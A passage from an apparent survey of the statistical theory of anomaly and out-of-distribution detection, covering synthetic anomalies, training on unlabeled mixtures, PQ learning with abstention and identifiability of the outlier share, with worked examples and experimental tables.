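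This detector's level-set error is below 0.003%, yet it accepts every outlier in the space between the two cubes. A guarantee on level-set error is therefore less informative in higher dimensions.

Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, calculate how quickly a neural network learns the level set from n ordinary inputs and n′ background samples, which they call synthetic anomalies. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that its excess risk shrinks at least as fast as

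min(n, n′)^(−α(q+1)/(d+α(q+2))),

where d is the number of dimensions, q comes from the noise condition, and α measures the smoothness of h. This rate matches the best possible for densities of that smoothness. When α = q = 1, the exponent is −2/(d + 3). Halving the bound then takes 4 times as many samples in one dimension, about 90 times as many in ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as many in 119. Real data may be easier than this worst case.

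Their main test used NSL-KDD, a dataset of normal network traffic and four types of attack, with 119 features per record. They trained on 53,875 normal records and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the fraction of rejected inputs that are outliers, and recall is the fraction of outliers that the detector rejects. A perfect detector has an AUPR of 1, while random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of outliers in the test data.

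Since the rate depends on the smaller of n and n′, Zhou and colleagues recommend using as many synthetic anomalies as ordinary inputs. With n′ = n, the AUPR was 0.907 for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, and 0.937 for probes, which scan it for weaknesses. With n′ = 30n, these fell to 0.799 and 0.733. The theorem explains why extra synthetic anomalies might not help, but not why they lowered the AUPR.

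The network also overfit to the synthetic anomalies. For two of the four attack types, accuracy fell as the training set grew, because the network scored uniform noise very low but put many real attacks on the ordinary side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off so that the detector rejected 5% of held-out normal traffic improved the results. Researchers who work with images often use collections of natural photographs as outliers instead of uniform noise.

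Another way to reduce the number of samples is to estimate less than the full density. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, consider a fixed set of patterns, such as ranges of values for a few features. They divide each pattern's probability under P by its probability under a reference density, and reject an input if it matches any pattern whose ratio is below a threshold. Suppose there are H patterns, each with reference probability at least u. To estimate every ratio to within ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

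n ≥ (2/(ε²u²)) ln(2H/δ)

ordinary examples. With 1,000 patterns, u = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 212,000, whatever the number of dimensions. The method needs no background samples if the reference probabilities can be calculated, as they can for boxes under a uniform density. But it accepts any outlier that matches only common patterns.

### Training on known anomalies alone

A developer may have examples of some kinds of anomaly but not of others. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study how to combine these known anomalies with synthetic ones. They first describe two problems with training a classifier only on ordinary inputs and known anomalies.

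The classifier may accept inputs that are rare in both groups. Suppose the ordinary inputs are blood pressure readings from healthy people and the known anomalies are readings from patients with high blood pressure. A very low reading is rare among healthy people but even rarer among these patients. Its density is therefore higher under the ordinary data than under the anomalies, so the classifier accepts a reading that should cause concern.

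The other problem is that the function the network has to learn can jump. At each input, this function is the probability that the input is ordinary minus the probability that it is an anomaly. If the ordinary inputs and known anomalies occupy regions that touch but don't overlap, the function jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary. A neural network of the kind they study computes a continuous function, so it must be off by at least 1 somewhere. Their bound on the excess risk depends on the network's largest error, so it guarantees nothing useful in this case.

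This second problem is less serious than the first, because it affects the proof more than the detector. A classifier only needs to output the correct sign on each side of the boundary. In one dimension, a single cut-off at the boundary makes no errors, and a learner can find a good cut-off from a modest number of examples.

### Mixing known and synthetic anomalies

Lau and colleagues propose labeling both the known anomalies and a set of uniform samples "anomaly". Let v be the density of the known anomalies relative to the uniform background, and let w be their share of the weight given to anomalies. The combined anomaly density is

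a(x) = w × v(x) + (1 − w).

The detector accepts x if h(x)/a(x) > ρ. Since a(x) is at least 1 − w everywhere, this ratio can't be large where ordinary inputs are rare, so the detector will reject a very low blood pressure reading if ρ is high enough. The uniform part also removes the jump if h and v are continuous.

Removing the jump can make the detector reject some ordinary inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the known anomalies have a triangular density between 0 and 0.5 and the ordinary inputs have one between 0.5 and 1, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them perfectly. With w = 1/2 and equal weight on ordinary inputs and anomalies, the best detector accepts only the numbers between about 0.531 and 0.969, so it rejects about 1.6% of ordinary inputs.

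We can also apply the method to the density h(x) = 2x. Let the known anomalies be uniform between 0.25 and 0.5, so that v = 4 there, and keep ρ = 0.5. The table shows the best detector for each kind of training data, with its miss rates for outliers spread evenly over three different intervals:

| Anomalies used in training | Region rejected | False alarm rate | Miss rate, 0 to 0.125 | Miss rate, 0.125 to 0.25 | Miss rate, 0.25 to 0.5 |
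|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 0 to 0.25 | 6.25% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Known only | 0.25 to 0.5 | 18.75% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Half known, half uniform | 0 to 0.125 and 0.25 to 0.5 | 20.3% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The detector trained on the mixture catches the known anomalies and the numbers closest to zero, but it accepts outliers between 0.125 and 0.25. The detector trained on uniform samples alone catches these outliers because it rejects everything up to 0.25. Giving half of the anomaly weight to known anomalies halves the threshold everywhere else, from 0.5 to 0.25. Raising ρ to 1 would restore the threshold to 0.5, but the false alarm rate would then be 25%.

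Lau and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on the mixture approaches the best detector for that mixture. Up to logarithmic factors, its rate of convergence matches the one Zhou and colleagues found for synthetic anomalies alone, but it depends on the smallest of three samples (ordinary inputs, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies). A developer with a million ordinary inputs, a million synthetic anomalies and 50 known ones gets only the guarantee that 50 of each would give. The theorem gives no guarantee about anomalies that the best detector for the mixture accepts, such as those between 0.125 and 0.25 in the example.

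They turn this into a bound on level-set error using an inequality from Steinwart and colleagues, but they print it with the inequality sign reversed in the June 2025 version of their paper. The reversed version is false. With the triangular density, a detector that wrongly rejects a tiny interval of length ℓ near 1 has an excess risk and a level-set error both close to ℓ, but the reversed inequality would require a level-set error of at least a constant times √ℓ.

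### Results on five datasets

Lau and colleagues tested the method on network traffic (NSL-KDD), two sets of medical records (Thyroid and Arrhythmia), photographs of manufactured products (MVTec) and harmful text (AdvBench). They trained each classifier with and without synthetic anomalies, using as many synthetic anomalies as real training examples. The table gives the average AUPR over three runs for the first three datasets:

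| Dataset and anomaly type | In training? | Random scores | Without synthetic anomalies | With synthetic anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, denial of service | No | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| NSL-KDD, probe | No | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| NSL-KDD, known attack type | Yes | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| Thyroid, hyperfunction | No | 0.023 | 0.565 | 0.817 |
| Thyroid, subnormal | Yes | 0.053 | 0.512 | 0.751 |
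| Arrhythmia, all unseen types | No | 0.751 | 0.854 | 0.846 |

Without synthetic anomalies, the classifier did worse than random scores on both of the unseen attack types shown, as we would expect from the blood pressure example. On Thyroid, synthetic anomalies also made training more reliable, reducing the standard deviation across runs from 0.465 to 0.039 for hyperfunction.

Across all five datasets, synthetic anomalies improved the AUPR for 19 of 24 unseen categories and 5 of 7 known ones. The first count depends heavily on MVTec, whose product types make up 14 of the 24 categories. The researchers also added synthetic anomalies to four existing methods:

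| Method | Unseen categories improved, of 24 | Known categories improved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 19 | 5 |
| ES, a classifier with a different activation function | 16 | 7 |
| DROCC, which also generates its own anomalies | 19 | 5 |
| ABC, a classifier built on an autoencoder | 18 | 2 |
| DeepSAD, which trains an autoencoder first | 9 | 2 |

Both methods that use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, usually became worse at detecting known anomalies. Lau and colleagues suggest that the synthetic anomalies diluted the information from the known ones.

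They also varied the number of synthetic anomalies on NSL-KDD, which has about 70,000 real training examples:

| Synthetic anomalies per real example | Denial of service (unseen) | Probe (unseen) | Known attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.298 |

Most of the improvement on unseen attacks came from the first 70 or so synthetic anomalies. That is too few points to trace the boundary of a level set in 119 dimensions, so the convergence theorem probably doesn't explain the improvement. More likely, even a few uniform samples make the network less likely to accept everything that differs from the known attacks.

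Training on known anomalies may even have made unseen attacks harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues trained a network of the same width and depth on the same dataset, but without any known anomalies. Their AUPR was 0.907 for denial of service and 0.937 for probes, compared with 0.793 and 0.649 for the mixture. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in other details of training. But the triangular example shows how such a loss can occur, since weight given to known anomalies lowers the threshold for rejecting everything else.

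## What can be learned from an unlabeled mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers?

A background distribution is a guess about where outliers lie, whereas an unlabeled batch of inputs from a system in use contains actual outliers. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, argued that a learner should train a classifier to separate a clean sample of ordinary inputs from such a batch. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) developed the theory further in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*.

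Let T be the distribution of the batch, a mixture of P with weight 1 − π and Q with weight π. The learner has samples from P and T but does not know Q or π.

### The mixture in place of the outliers

At a given false alarm rate, the best detector rejects the inputs with the highest values of q(x)/p(x). The learner can't estimate this ratio directly, because it has no separate sample from Q. It can estimate the ratio of the mixture's density to that of P, which is

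t(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

If π is above zero, the left side rises exactly when q(x)/p(x) rises. The two ratios rank inputs in the same order, so the best detector for telling P from T is also the best for telling P from Q at the same false alarm rate. This holds even if P and Q overlap. The learner doesn't need to know π, because π changes the values of the ratio on the left but not their order.

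In the last section's example, ordinary inputs had the triangular density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, and outliers were uniform between 0.25 and 0.5. At a false alarm rate of 6.25%, the level-set detector rejected the numbers below 0.25 and missed every outlier. If π = 0.2, the ratio t(x)/p(x) falls from 2.4 at 0.25 to 1.6 at 0.5, and is 0.8 everywhere else. At the same false alarm rate, a learner that estimates this ratio well will reject the numbers from 0.25 to about 0.354 and miss 59% of the outliers, the lowest miss rate possible at that false alarm rate.

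With a mixture, a learner can also solve some problems that are impossible with ordinary samples alone. When Q was uniform on one of 100 cells and P covered them all, a learner could not identify the cell from any number of ordinary examples. In a batch of 100 unlabeled inputs with π = 0.2, that cell contains about 21 inputs on average, while each of the others contains fewer than one.

The gapped intervals also become easy. In that example, Q always produced the same number and P was continuous, so any number that appears twice in the batch must be the outlier. With π = 0.2, a batch of 22 inputs contains the outlier at least twice with probability above 0.95, however narrow the gap is.

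### The cost of rare outliers

The learner pays for the missing labels when outliers are rare. If a detector has false alarm rate F and miss rate M, it accepts a mixture input with probability

(1 − π)(1 − F) + πM.

At a fixed false alarm rate, only the last term can vary. A detector whose miss rate is too high by some amount therefore accepts too many mixture inputs by only π times that amount. Turning this around,

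excess miss rate = (excess acceptance of the mixture)/π.

With π = 0.02, a learner whose acceptance rate on the mixture is within 0.005 of the best may have a miss rate as much as 0.25 above the lowest possible. If the false alarm rate exceeds its limit by e, Blanchard and colleagues' bound adds (1 − π)e to the numerator, because rejecting extra ordinary inputs lowers the acceptance rate on the mixture and can hide missed outliers. With e also equal to 0.005, the bound is about 0.5.

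For example, suppose that regions A and B each hold 5% of P, that all outliers lie in one of them, and that the false alarm limit is 5%. The learner has to choose which region to reject. One known outlier would show which is correct. With an unlabeled batch and π = 0.02, the region with the outliers holds 6.9% of the mixture and the other holds 4.9%. Choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 800 unlabeled inputs, of which about 16 are outliers. With π = 0.002, it takes about 69,000 inputs, of which about 138 are outliers. The learner therefore needs more outliers as well as more inputs when outliers are rarer.

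For a class of VC dimension d, with n unlabeled inputs and m clean ones, Blanchard and colleagues bound the excess miss rate by a constant times

(1/π) × (√(d/n) + √(d/m)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep this bound fixed when π falls by a factor of 10, both samples must grow by a factor of about 100.

The square roots are hard to avoid. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) showed in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* that even with samples from Q and exact knowledge of P, the worst-case excess miss rate is of order √(d/n) for most classes. The exceptions are classes such as "accept numbers up to t", where a stricter detector always rejects everything a more lenient one does. For these classes, the learner doesn't need to see any outliers, because it can choose the strictest detector that the false alarm limit allows.

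The rarity of outliers matters less when we measure a detector by the fraction of accepted inputs that are ordinary. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for this fraction divides by the probability of accepting an input instead of by π. With a false alarm limit of 5% and π = 0.02, the best detector accepts at least 93% of inputs, so dividing by this probability hardly changes the bound.

### What consistency requires

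Among the detectors that meet a slightly relaxed false alarm limit on the clean sample, the learner in this analysis picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled inputs. If the class of detectors grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data and can approximate every possible detector, the miss rate approaches the lowest possible at that limit. This is true for every P, every Q and every π above zero. Q may contain some of P, although that makes π ambiguous, as the next section explains. As with other results for unlimited classes, no single sample size is enough for every pair of P and Q.

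The guarantee assumes that the ordinary inputs in the batch still follow P. Suppose a hospital buys a new camera, and the share of ordinary photographs with a bright background rises from 5% to 15%. The outliers make up 2% of the batch and all fall in another region, which holds 5% of ordinary photographs before and after the change. Relative to the old clean sample, bright photographs are now 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 times as common in the batch, while photographs in the region with the outliers are only (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02)/0.05 = 1.38 times as common. With a false alarm limit of 5%, the learner therefore rejects the bright photographs, which are 15% of the current ordinary inputs, and misses every outlier.

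The test outliers must also come from the same distribution Q as the outliers in the batch. If a new type of outlier appears after training, this learner has not been trained on examples of it, and neither has a learner with labeled outliers.

### Batches with few outliers or none

When the batch contains no outliers (π = 0), it has the same distribution as the clean sample, so the classifier can't learn to tell them apart and ranks inputs arbitrarily. Blanchard and colleagues propose adding a small number of uniform samples to the batch. With no outliers present, the classifier then separates ordinary inputs from the uniform samples and finds a level set of the ordinary inputs' density. The share of uniform samples must shrink as the batch grows, so that any outliers eventually outnumber them, but slowly enough that the classifier can still learn from the uniform samples when π = 0.

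They tested this on 18 standard classification datasets, treating one class as ordinary and the other as outliers. The detectors used kernel density estimates, which average a small bell curve around each example. The table gives the AUC averaged over the 18 datasets, with half as many uniform samples as unlabeled inputs in the last row:

| Training data | π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
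| Clean sample only | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Clean sample and batch | 0.852 | 0.752 | 0.698 | 0.510 |
| Clean sample, batch and uniform samples | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.698 |

With π = 0.1, using the batch alone works slightly worse than using no batch. Some of these datasets are small, so their batches contained fewer than ten outliers at this setting. The batch helps most when outliers lie among typical ordinary inputs. On ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, the detector trained on clean data had an AUC of 0.256, well below chance, and using the batch with π = 0.5 raised it to 0.926.

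### Sample sizes when a perfect detector exists

If some detector in the class is perfect, the learner can use the rule from the section on reference samples. Among the detectors that accept every clean example, it chooses the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled inputs.

The rule works because the perfect detector is one of the candidates, and it accepts exactly the ordinary inputs in the batch. The chosen detector accepts no more inputs than that, so the outliers it accepts cannot outnumber the ordinary inputs it rejects. Apart from sampling error,

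π × miss rate ≤ (1 − π) × false alarm rate.

A large enough clean sample keeps the false alarm rate low for every candidate, and this inequality then limits the miss rate. Rare outliers again make the miss rate harder to limit. If outliers make up 2% of the mixture (π = 0.02), the false alarm rate must be about 0.1% to guarantee a miss rate below 5%.

For a class of VC dimension d, Mansouri and Ben-David show that a risk of at most ε takes on the order of

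(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples of each kind. For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 240 clean and 240 unlabeled inputs, before a constant factor. By the same kind of count, a reference sample in which only half the inputs came from the test distribution required about 9,600.

The number of clean examples is close to optimal. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε of them, even with unlimited unlabeled data. For unlabeled inputs, the lower bound from the section on reference samples has the claw number in place of d. The claw number is never larger than the VC dimension but can be smaller. For half-planes, the claw number is 1 and the VC dimension is 3. If the class contains every detector that rejects at most k points, both numbers equal k and the bounds nearly match. For other classes, the optimal number of unlabeled inputs may lie anywhere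 between the two bounds.

A perfect detector also makes the learner less sensitive to changes in P. Suppose the clean sample comes from a distribution that never produces outliers and gives every region at least a fraction r of the probability that P gives it. The same rule still works, but it needs roughly 1/r times as many clean examples and no additional unlabeled ones. The learner must accept every clean example here, whereas in the camera example the bright photographs did harm because it was allowed to reject some.

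Clean examples from regions where test inputs never occur are a greater problem. A detector that is perfect on the test inputs may reject some of these examples, so the rule would exclude it. Mansouri and Ben-David divide the space into small boxes, discard clean examples in boxes that contain no unlabeled input, and then apply the rule. Their guarantee requires a known margin between the ordinary and outlier regions, and the number of unlabeled inputs needed grows with the number of boxes. With a margin of 0.1 in a unit cube, there are 200 boxes in two dimensions and 10¹⁵ in ten. They also prove that exponential growth with the dimension is unavoidable in the worst case.

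### When no detector in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case, it matters whether the learner knows π. If it does, the required number of clean and unlabeled examples is of order d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. If it doesn't, no learner can guarantee a risk below

max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π)

times the lowest risk in the class. This factor is 4 when π = 0.2 and 49 when π = 0.02. The proof again lets P and Q both produce the same input every time, so any fixed decision is wrong 98% of the time at one of the two outlier shares 0.02 and 0.98.

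Mansouri and Ben-David also give a learner that attains this factor, apart from sampling error. It minimizes

(share of the batch accepted) + γ × (share of the clean sample rejected)

with γ = 1. With unlimited data, this quantity equals

(1 − π) + (γ − 1 + π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate.

When γ = 1, the learner weights both error rates equally, so it minimizes their sum. But the risk weights them by 1 − π and π, and this mismatch increases the risk by at most the factor above. A learner that knows π can set γ = 2(1 − π) to make the weights match.

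The guarantee with γ = 1 is weak when outliers are rare. Accepting every input has a risk of π, so when π = 0.02, the guarantee improves on this only if the lowest risk in the class is below about 0.0004.

A learner that knows only that outliers are rare can do much better. If it treats π as zero and sets γ = 2, then by Mansouri and Ben-David's more general theorem, its risk is at most (1 + π)/(1 − π) times the lowest, plus sampling error. That factor is 1.04 for π = 0.02 and 1.5 for π = 0.2. The factor of 49 applies to a learner that must allow for outliers making up 98% of the inputs, which most developers can rule out.

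Blanchard and colleagues needed no such knowledge because they used the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

### Filtering the batch before training

With a large neural network, searching for the best detector in a class is impractical. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead pick out likely outliers from the batch and train a detector on those. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has five steps:

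1. Train a classifier on the clean, labeled ordinary inputs.
2. For each unlabeled input, take the classifier's own prediction as the label and compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how the network's parameters would have to change to fit that input better. Subtract the average gradient of the clean inputs.
3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, and score each unlabeled input by its squared length in that direction.
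4. Keep the inputs whose score is above a threshold that, for example, 95% of clean inputs stay below. These are the candidate outliers.
5. Train a detector to separate the clean inputs from the candidates.

Ordinary inputs should have small scores because the classifier already fits them. If outliers shift the average gradient of the batch, the chosen direction will tend to point toward them.

The theory bounds the share of outliers that the filter misses and the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly keeps. From these bounds, Du and colleagues derive a bound on the sum of the final detector's average losses on ordinary inputs and on outliers. With enough data, this sum approaches the lowest achievable by any classifier in the class if some classifier fits the ordinary inputs almost perfectly and the batch's average gradient is far enough from that of ordinary inputs. If the fit can be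 perfect, the required distance is about √π.

This second condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare. Outliers make up only a share π of the batch, so the distance between those two averages is π times the distance between the average gradient of outliers and that of ordinary inputs. This second distance must therefore be at least about 1/√π, which is 3.2 for π = 0.1 and 10 for π = 0.01. Du and colleagues found that the condition held for photographs of textures mixed with CIFAR-100 at outlier shares from 0.05 to 1.

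The theorem also requires the number of clean inputs to be at least on the order of the number of network parameters. The experiments used 25,000 clean images and a network with many more parameters than that, so the bound doesn't explain how well the method worked.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ordinary inputs and five other image collections as outliers, one at a time, with π = 0.1. The batch and the test contained different images from the same outlier collection. The table gives the average miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%:

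| Method | Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+, based on distances to clean examples | Clean only | 10.30% | 46.40% |
| ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activations | Clean only | 17.03% | 42.81% |
| Outlier exposure | Clean and batch | 7.38% | 18.89% |
| WOODS, which trains on the batch without filtering it | Clean and batch | 3.77% | 7.80% |
| SAL | Clean and batch | 0.71% | 1.88% |

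Outliers that resemble ordinary inputs remain harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ordinary inputs and CIFAR-100 as outliers, SAL missed 24.5% of the outliers and WOODS missed 38.9%. SAL also did worse when the outliers in the batch differed from those in the test. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and a batch whose outliers were miscellaneous web images, it missed an average of 7.5% of outliers across the same five collections, compared with 0.71% when the batch matched the test.

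Du and colleagues also varied π, with CIFAR-100 as ordinary inputs and textures as outliers. From their filtering errors, we can calculate the share of candidates that were real outliers:

| π in the batch | Outliers the filter missed | Ordinary inputs it kept | Outlier share among candidates | Final miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.73% |
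| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.64% |

Even when almost half of the candidates were ordinary images, the final detector missed fewer than 6% of outliers. The density-ratio argument suggests this is because ordinary images among the candidates needn't change the ranking of inputs, and filtering makes outliers a much larger share of the data. But the argument doesn't strictly apply after filtering, because the ordinary images that the filter keeps are unusual and don't follow P. The final miss rate also hardly depended on π, probably because textures overlap little with CIFAR-100, so a moderate number of them is enough to place the boundary.

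### Abstaining where the training labels give no answer

Some outliers do no harm if the model accepts them, because it labels them correctly anyway. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this idea to obtain a guarantee for any test distribution. Every input has a correct label, given by an unknown function f in a known class. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled ones from the test distribution T. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which it abstains. PQ learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

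false alarm rate + probability that a test input is accepted and mislabeled ≤ ε.

(The name comes from calling the test distribution Q. Here Q stands only for outliers, so we keep T.)

The requirement limits how often the learner abstains on inputs from P but not from T, since it may have to abstain on every test input if all of them are unfamiliar. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that without any limit, a model could satisfy the guarantee by always abstaining. If T is a mixture in which a fraction π of inputs are outliers, the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε + π of test inputs.

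Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a classifier h that fits all the training labels. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a chosen share of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than the chosen share, so if the share is 5%, there are fewer than 20 rounds.

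When the search ends, h is wrong on at most the chosen share of the unlabeled test inputs that remain. Otherwise the search could still have found f, which fits every training label. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, because all the classifiers it considers agree on those examples. It therefore rarely abstains on new inputs from P.

The unlabeled test inputs are essential. If the classifier h is wrong about even one input, an adversary can submit that input repeatedly. A method that decides where to abstain before seeing the test inputs may accept every copy, but Rejectron, which uses the unlabeled test inputs, can detect the cluster of copies.

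For a class of VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, the bound on both errors and false alarms is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. For half-planes with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5.5% and at most 11% accepted mistakes. In supervised learning with a perfect classifier, the error falls faster, as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable here for some classes.

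PQ learning can't be relied on to detect outliers that have no correct label. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown cut-off, and the training data show that the cut-off is near 5. Every cut-off that fits the data gives 1,000 the label 1, so Rejectron accepts it. This is correct if 1,000 is a valid input, but if it comes from a broken sensor, Rejectron has missed an outlier even though the PQ guarantee still holds.

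When no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner must trade accepted mistakes against false alarms. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a learner whose rate of accepted mistakes is at most about b/η when its false alarm rate is η. Here b is the classifier's training error plus a measure of how poorly any single classifier fits both distributions. Choosing η = √b limits both error rates to about √b, or 10% when b = 0.01. This square-root dependence matches a lower bound by Goldwasser and colleagues.

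Rejectron also needs a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labeled sample, and this search can take too long even for simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compared PQ learning with a seemingly easier task, in which the learner may reject the whole test batch instead of judging each input. They proved that an efficient learner for the easier task yields an efficient PQ learner when P can be any distribution. When the first learner rejects a batch, it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. Their method turns this difference into a weak test for single inputs and combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The PQ learner labels test inputs in regions where it can do so reliably and abstains in regions where nearly all inputs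 come from the test batch.

The equivalence also means that both tasks are computationally hard for half-spaces, under a standard assumption about another learning problem. Klivans and colleagues avoid this hardness by letting the learner ask for the correct labels of points it chooses before it sees the test batch. The learner can then PQ-learn half-spaces efficiently for any P and any test distribution.

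## When can the share of outliers in a mixture be identified?

A learner with a clean sample and an unlabeled batch needs to know the share of outliers, π, to minimize risk, but not under the Neyman–Pearson criterion. As before, let T be the distribution of the batch, with density t. The detector with the lowest risk accepts x when t(x)/p(x) is at most 2(1 − π), so even a learner that knows this ratio exactly can't set the threshold without π.

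A developer also needs π to work out how many outliers a detector misses. Rearranging the last section's formula for the share of the batch that a detector accepts gives

miss rate = (share of the batch accepted − (1 − π)(1 − false alarm rate))/π.

Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and accepts 80% of the batch. Its miss rate is 20% if π = 0.2 and 35% if π = 0.25. Sometimes the developer only wants to know whether the batch contains any outliers (π > 0).

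In *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) point out that many methods for training on contaminated data require the outlier share as an input, although developers typically don't know it. They report a median share of 5% across 57 benchmark datasets.

### One mixture, many outlier shares

Suppose P is uniform on 0 to 1, and the batch distribution T has density 0.8 between 0 and 1 and density 0.2 between 1 and 2. Then π could be 0.2, with Q uniform on 1 to 2. It could also be 0.4, with Q uniform on 0 to 2, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Every π from 0.2 to 1 fits T for some Q. At π = 1, the batch contains no ordinary inputs and Q is the same as T. More data can't determine π, because P and T are the same in every case.

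The readings differ in how well a detector performs and in which detector is best:

| π | Miss rate when accepting numbers up to 1 | Risk of that detector | Risk of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

### Irreducibility

Blanchard and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing the smallest π consistent with the batch. This is the true value if Q is irreducible with respect to P, meaning that Q can't be written as βP + (1 − β)Q′ for any distribution Q′ and any β above zero. In the example, the uniform distribution on 1 to 2 is irreducible, but the uniform distribution on 0 to 2 isn't, because half of it is P.

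To see why irreducibility makes π unique, let β be the largest share of P in Q. It equals the infimum of Q(S)/P(S) over all regions S with positive probability under P, which is the smallest value the ratio reaches or approaches. Q can contain a share b of P only if Q(S) is at least bP(S) for every region S. This condition is also sufficient, because we can then subtract bP from Q without creating negative probabilities.

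The same reasoning gives the largest share of P in the batch:

κ = smallest value of T(S)/P(S) over all regions S with P(S) > 0.

Since T is a mixture of P and Q, T(S)/P(S) = (1 − π) + π × Q(S)/P(S). Taking the smallest value of each side gives

κ = 1 − π + πβ.

If Q is irreducible, then β = 0 and π = 1 − κ. P and T alone determine κ, so every irreducible Q consistent with them gives the same π. When P and T have densities, κ is the smallest value of t(x)/p(x) on the support of P, which is 0.8 in the example.

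### Anchor sets and bell curves

Disjoint supports guarantee irreducibility, but it is enough for P to have an anchor set, which is a region with positive probability under P and none under Q. If P covers 0 to 10 and Q covers 8 to 12, the interval from 0 to 8 is an anchor set. Sanderson and Scott (2013) argue in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* that such regions are common. For example, a sloppy handwritten digit may resemble several others, but some digits are unmistakable.

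Irreducibility doesn't require an anchor set either. Let P be a standard bell curve and let Q be the same curve moved 2 to the right. Both supports are the whole line, so there is no anchor set. But q(x)/p(x) = e^(2x − 2), which approaches zero as x moves left, so β = 0.

For normal distributions with different means, Q is irreducible if P is at least as wide as Q. If Q is wider, it has higher density than P far out in both tails, and q(x)/p(x) has a positive minimum, β. When P is standard normal and Q has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, β is about 0.11. If the mean of Q is 6 instead, β is about 0.001. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) notes this rapid decrease, which means that a failure of irreducibility may matter little when P and Q are far apart.

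### A lower bound from every detector

Suppose a detector accepts a share a of ordinary inputs and a share b of the batch. The ordinary inputs in the batch alone account for (1 − π)a of the accepted share, so b is at least (1 − π)a, and therefore

π ≥ 1 − b/a.

The earlier detector with a = 0.95 and b = 0.80 shows that π is at least 0.158.

The estimator of Blanchard and colleagues takes the largest such bound over a class of detectors. To allow for sampling error, it first raises the measured b by one margin and lowers the measured a by another. With a chosen confidence, these margins cover the sampling errors of all detectors in the class at once.

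For the two bell curves with π = 0.2, take the rules "accept numbers up to c". With 10,000 clean and 10,000 unlabeled inputs, a margin of 0.0136 covers every cut-off in one sample with probability at least 0.95, and so in both with probability at least 0.90. The table shows the bounds when the measured shares happen to equal the true ones:

| Cut-off c | Share of P accepted | Bound on π with unlimited data | Bound with 10,000 inputs of each kind |
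|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.162 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.181 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.200 | none |

Moving the cut-off left excludes more outliers, which in principle tightens the bound. But it also leaves fewer inputs to count. With more data, the best cut-off moves left and the bound approaches 0.2. The estimator uses richer classes as the samples grow, so it converges to π for every P and every irreducible Q.

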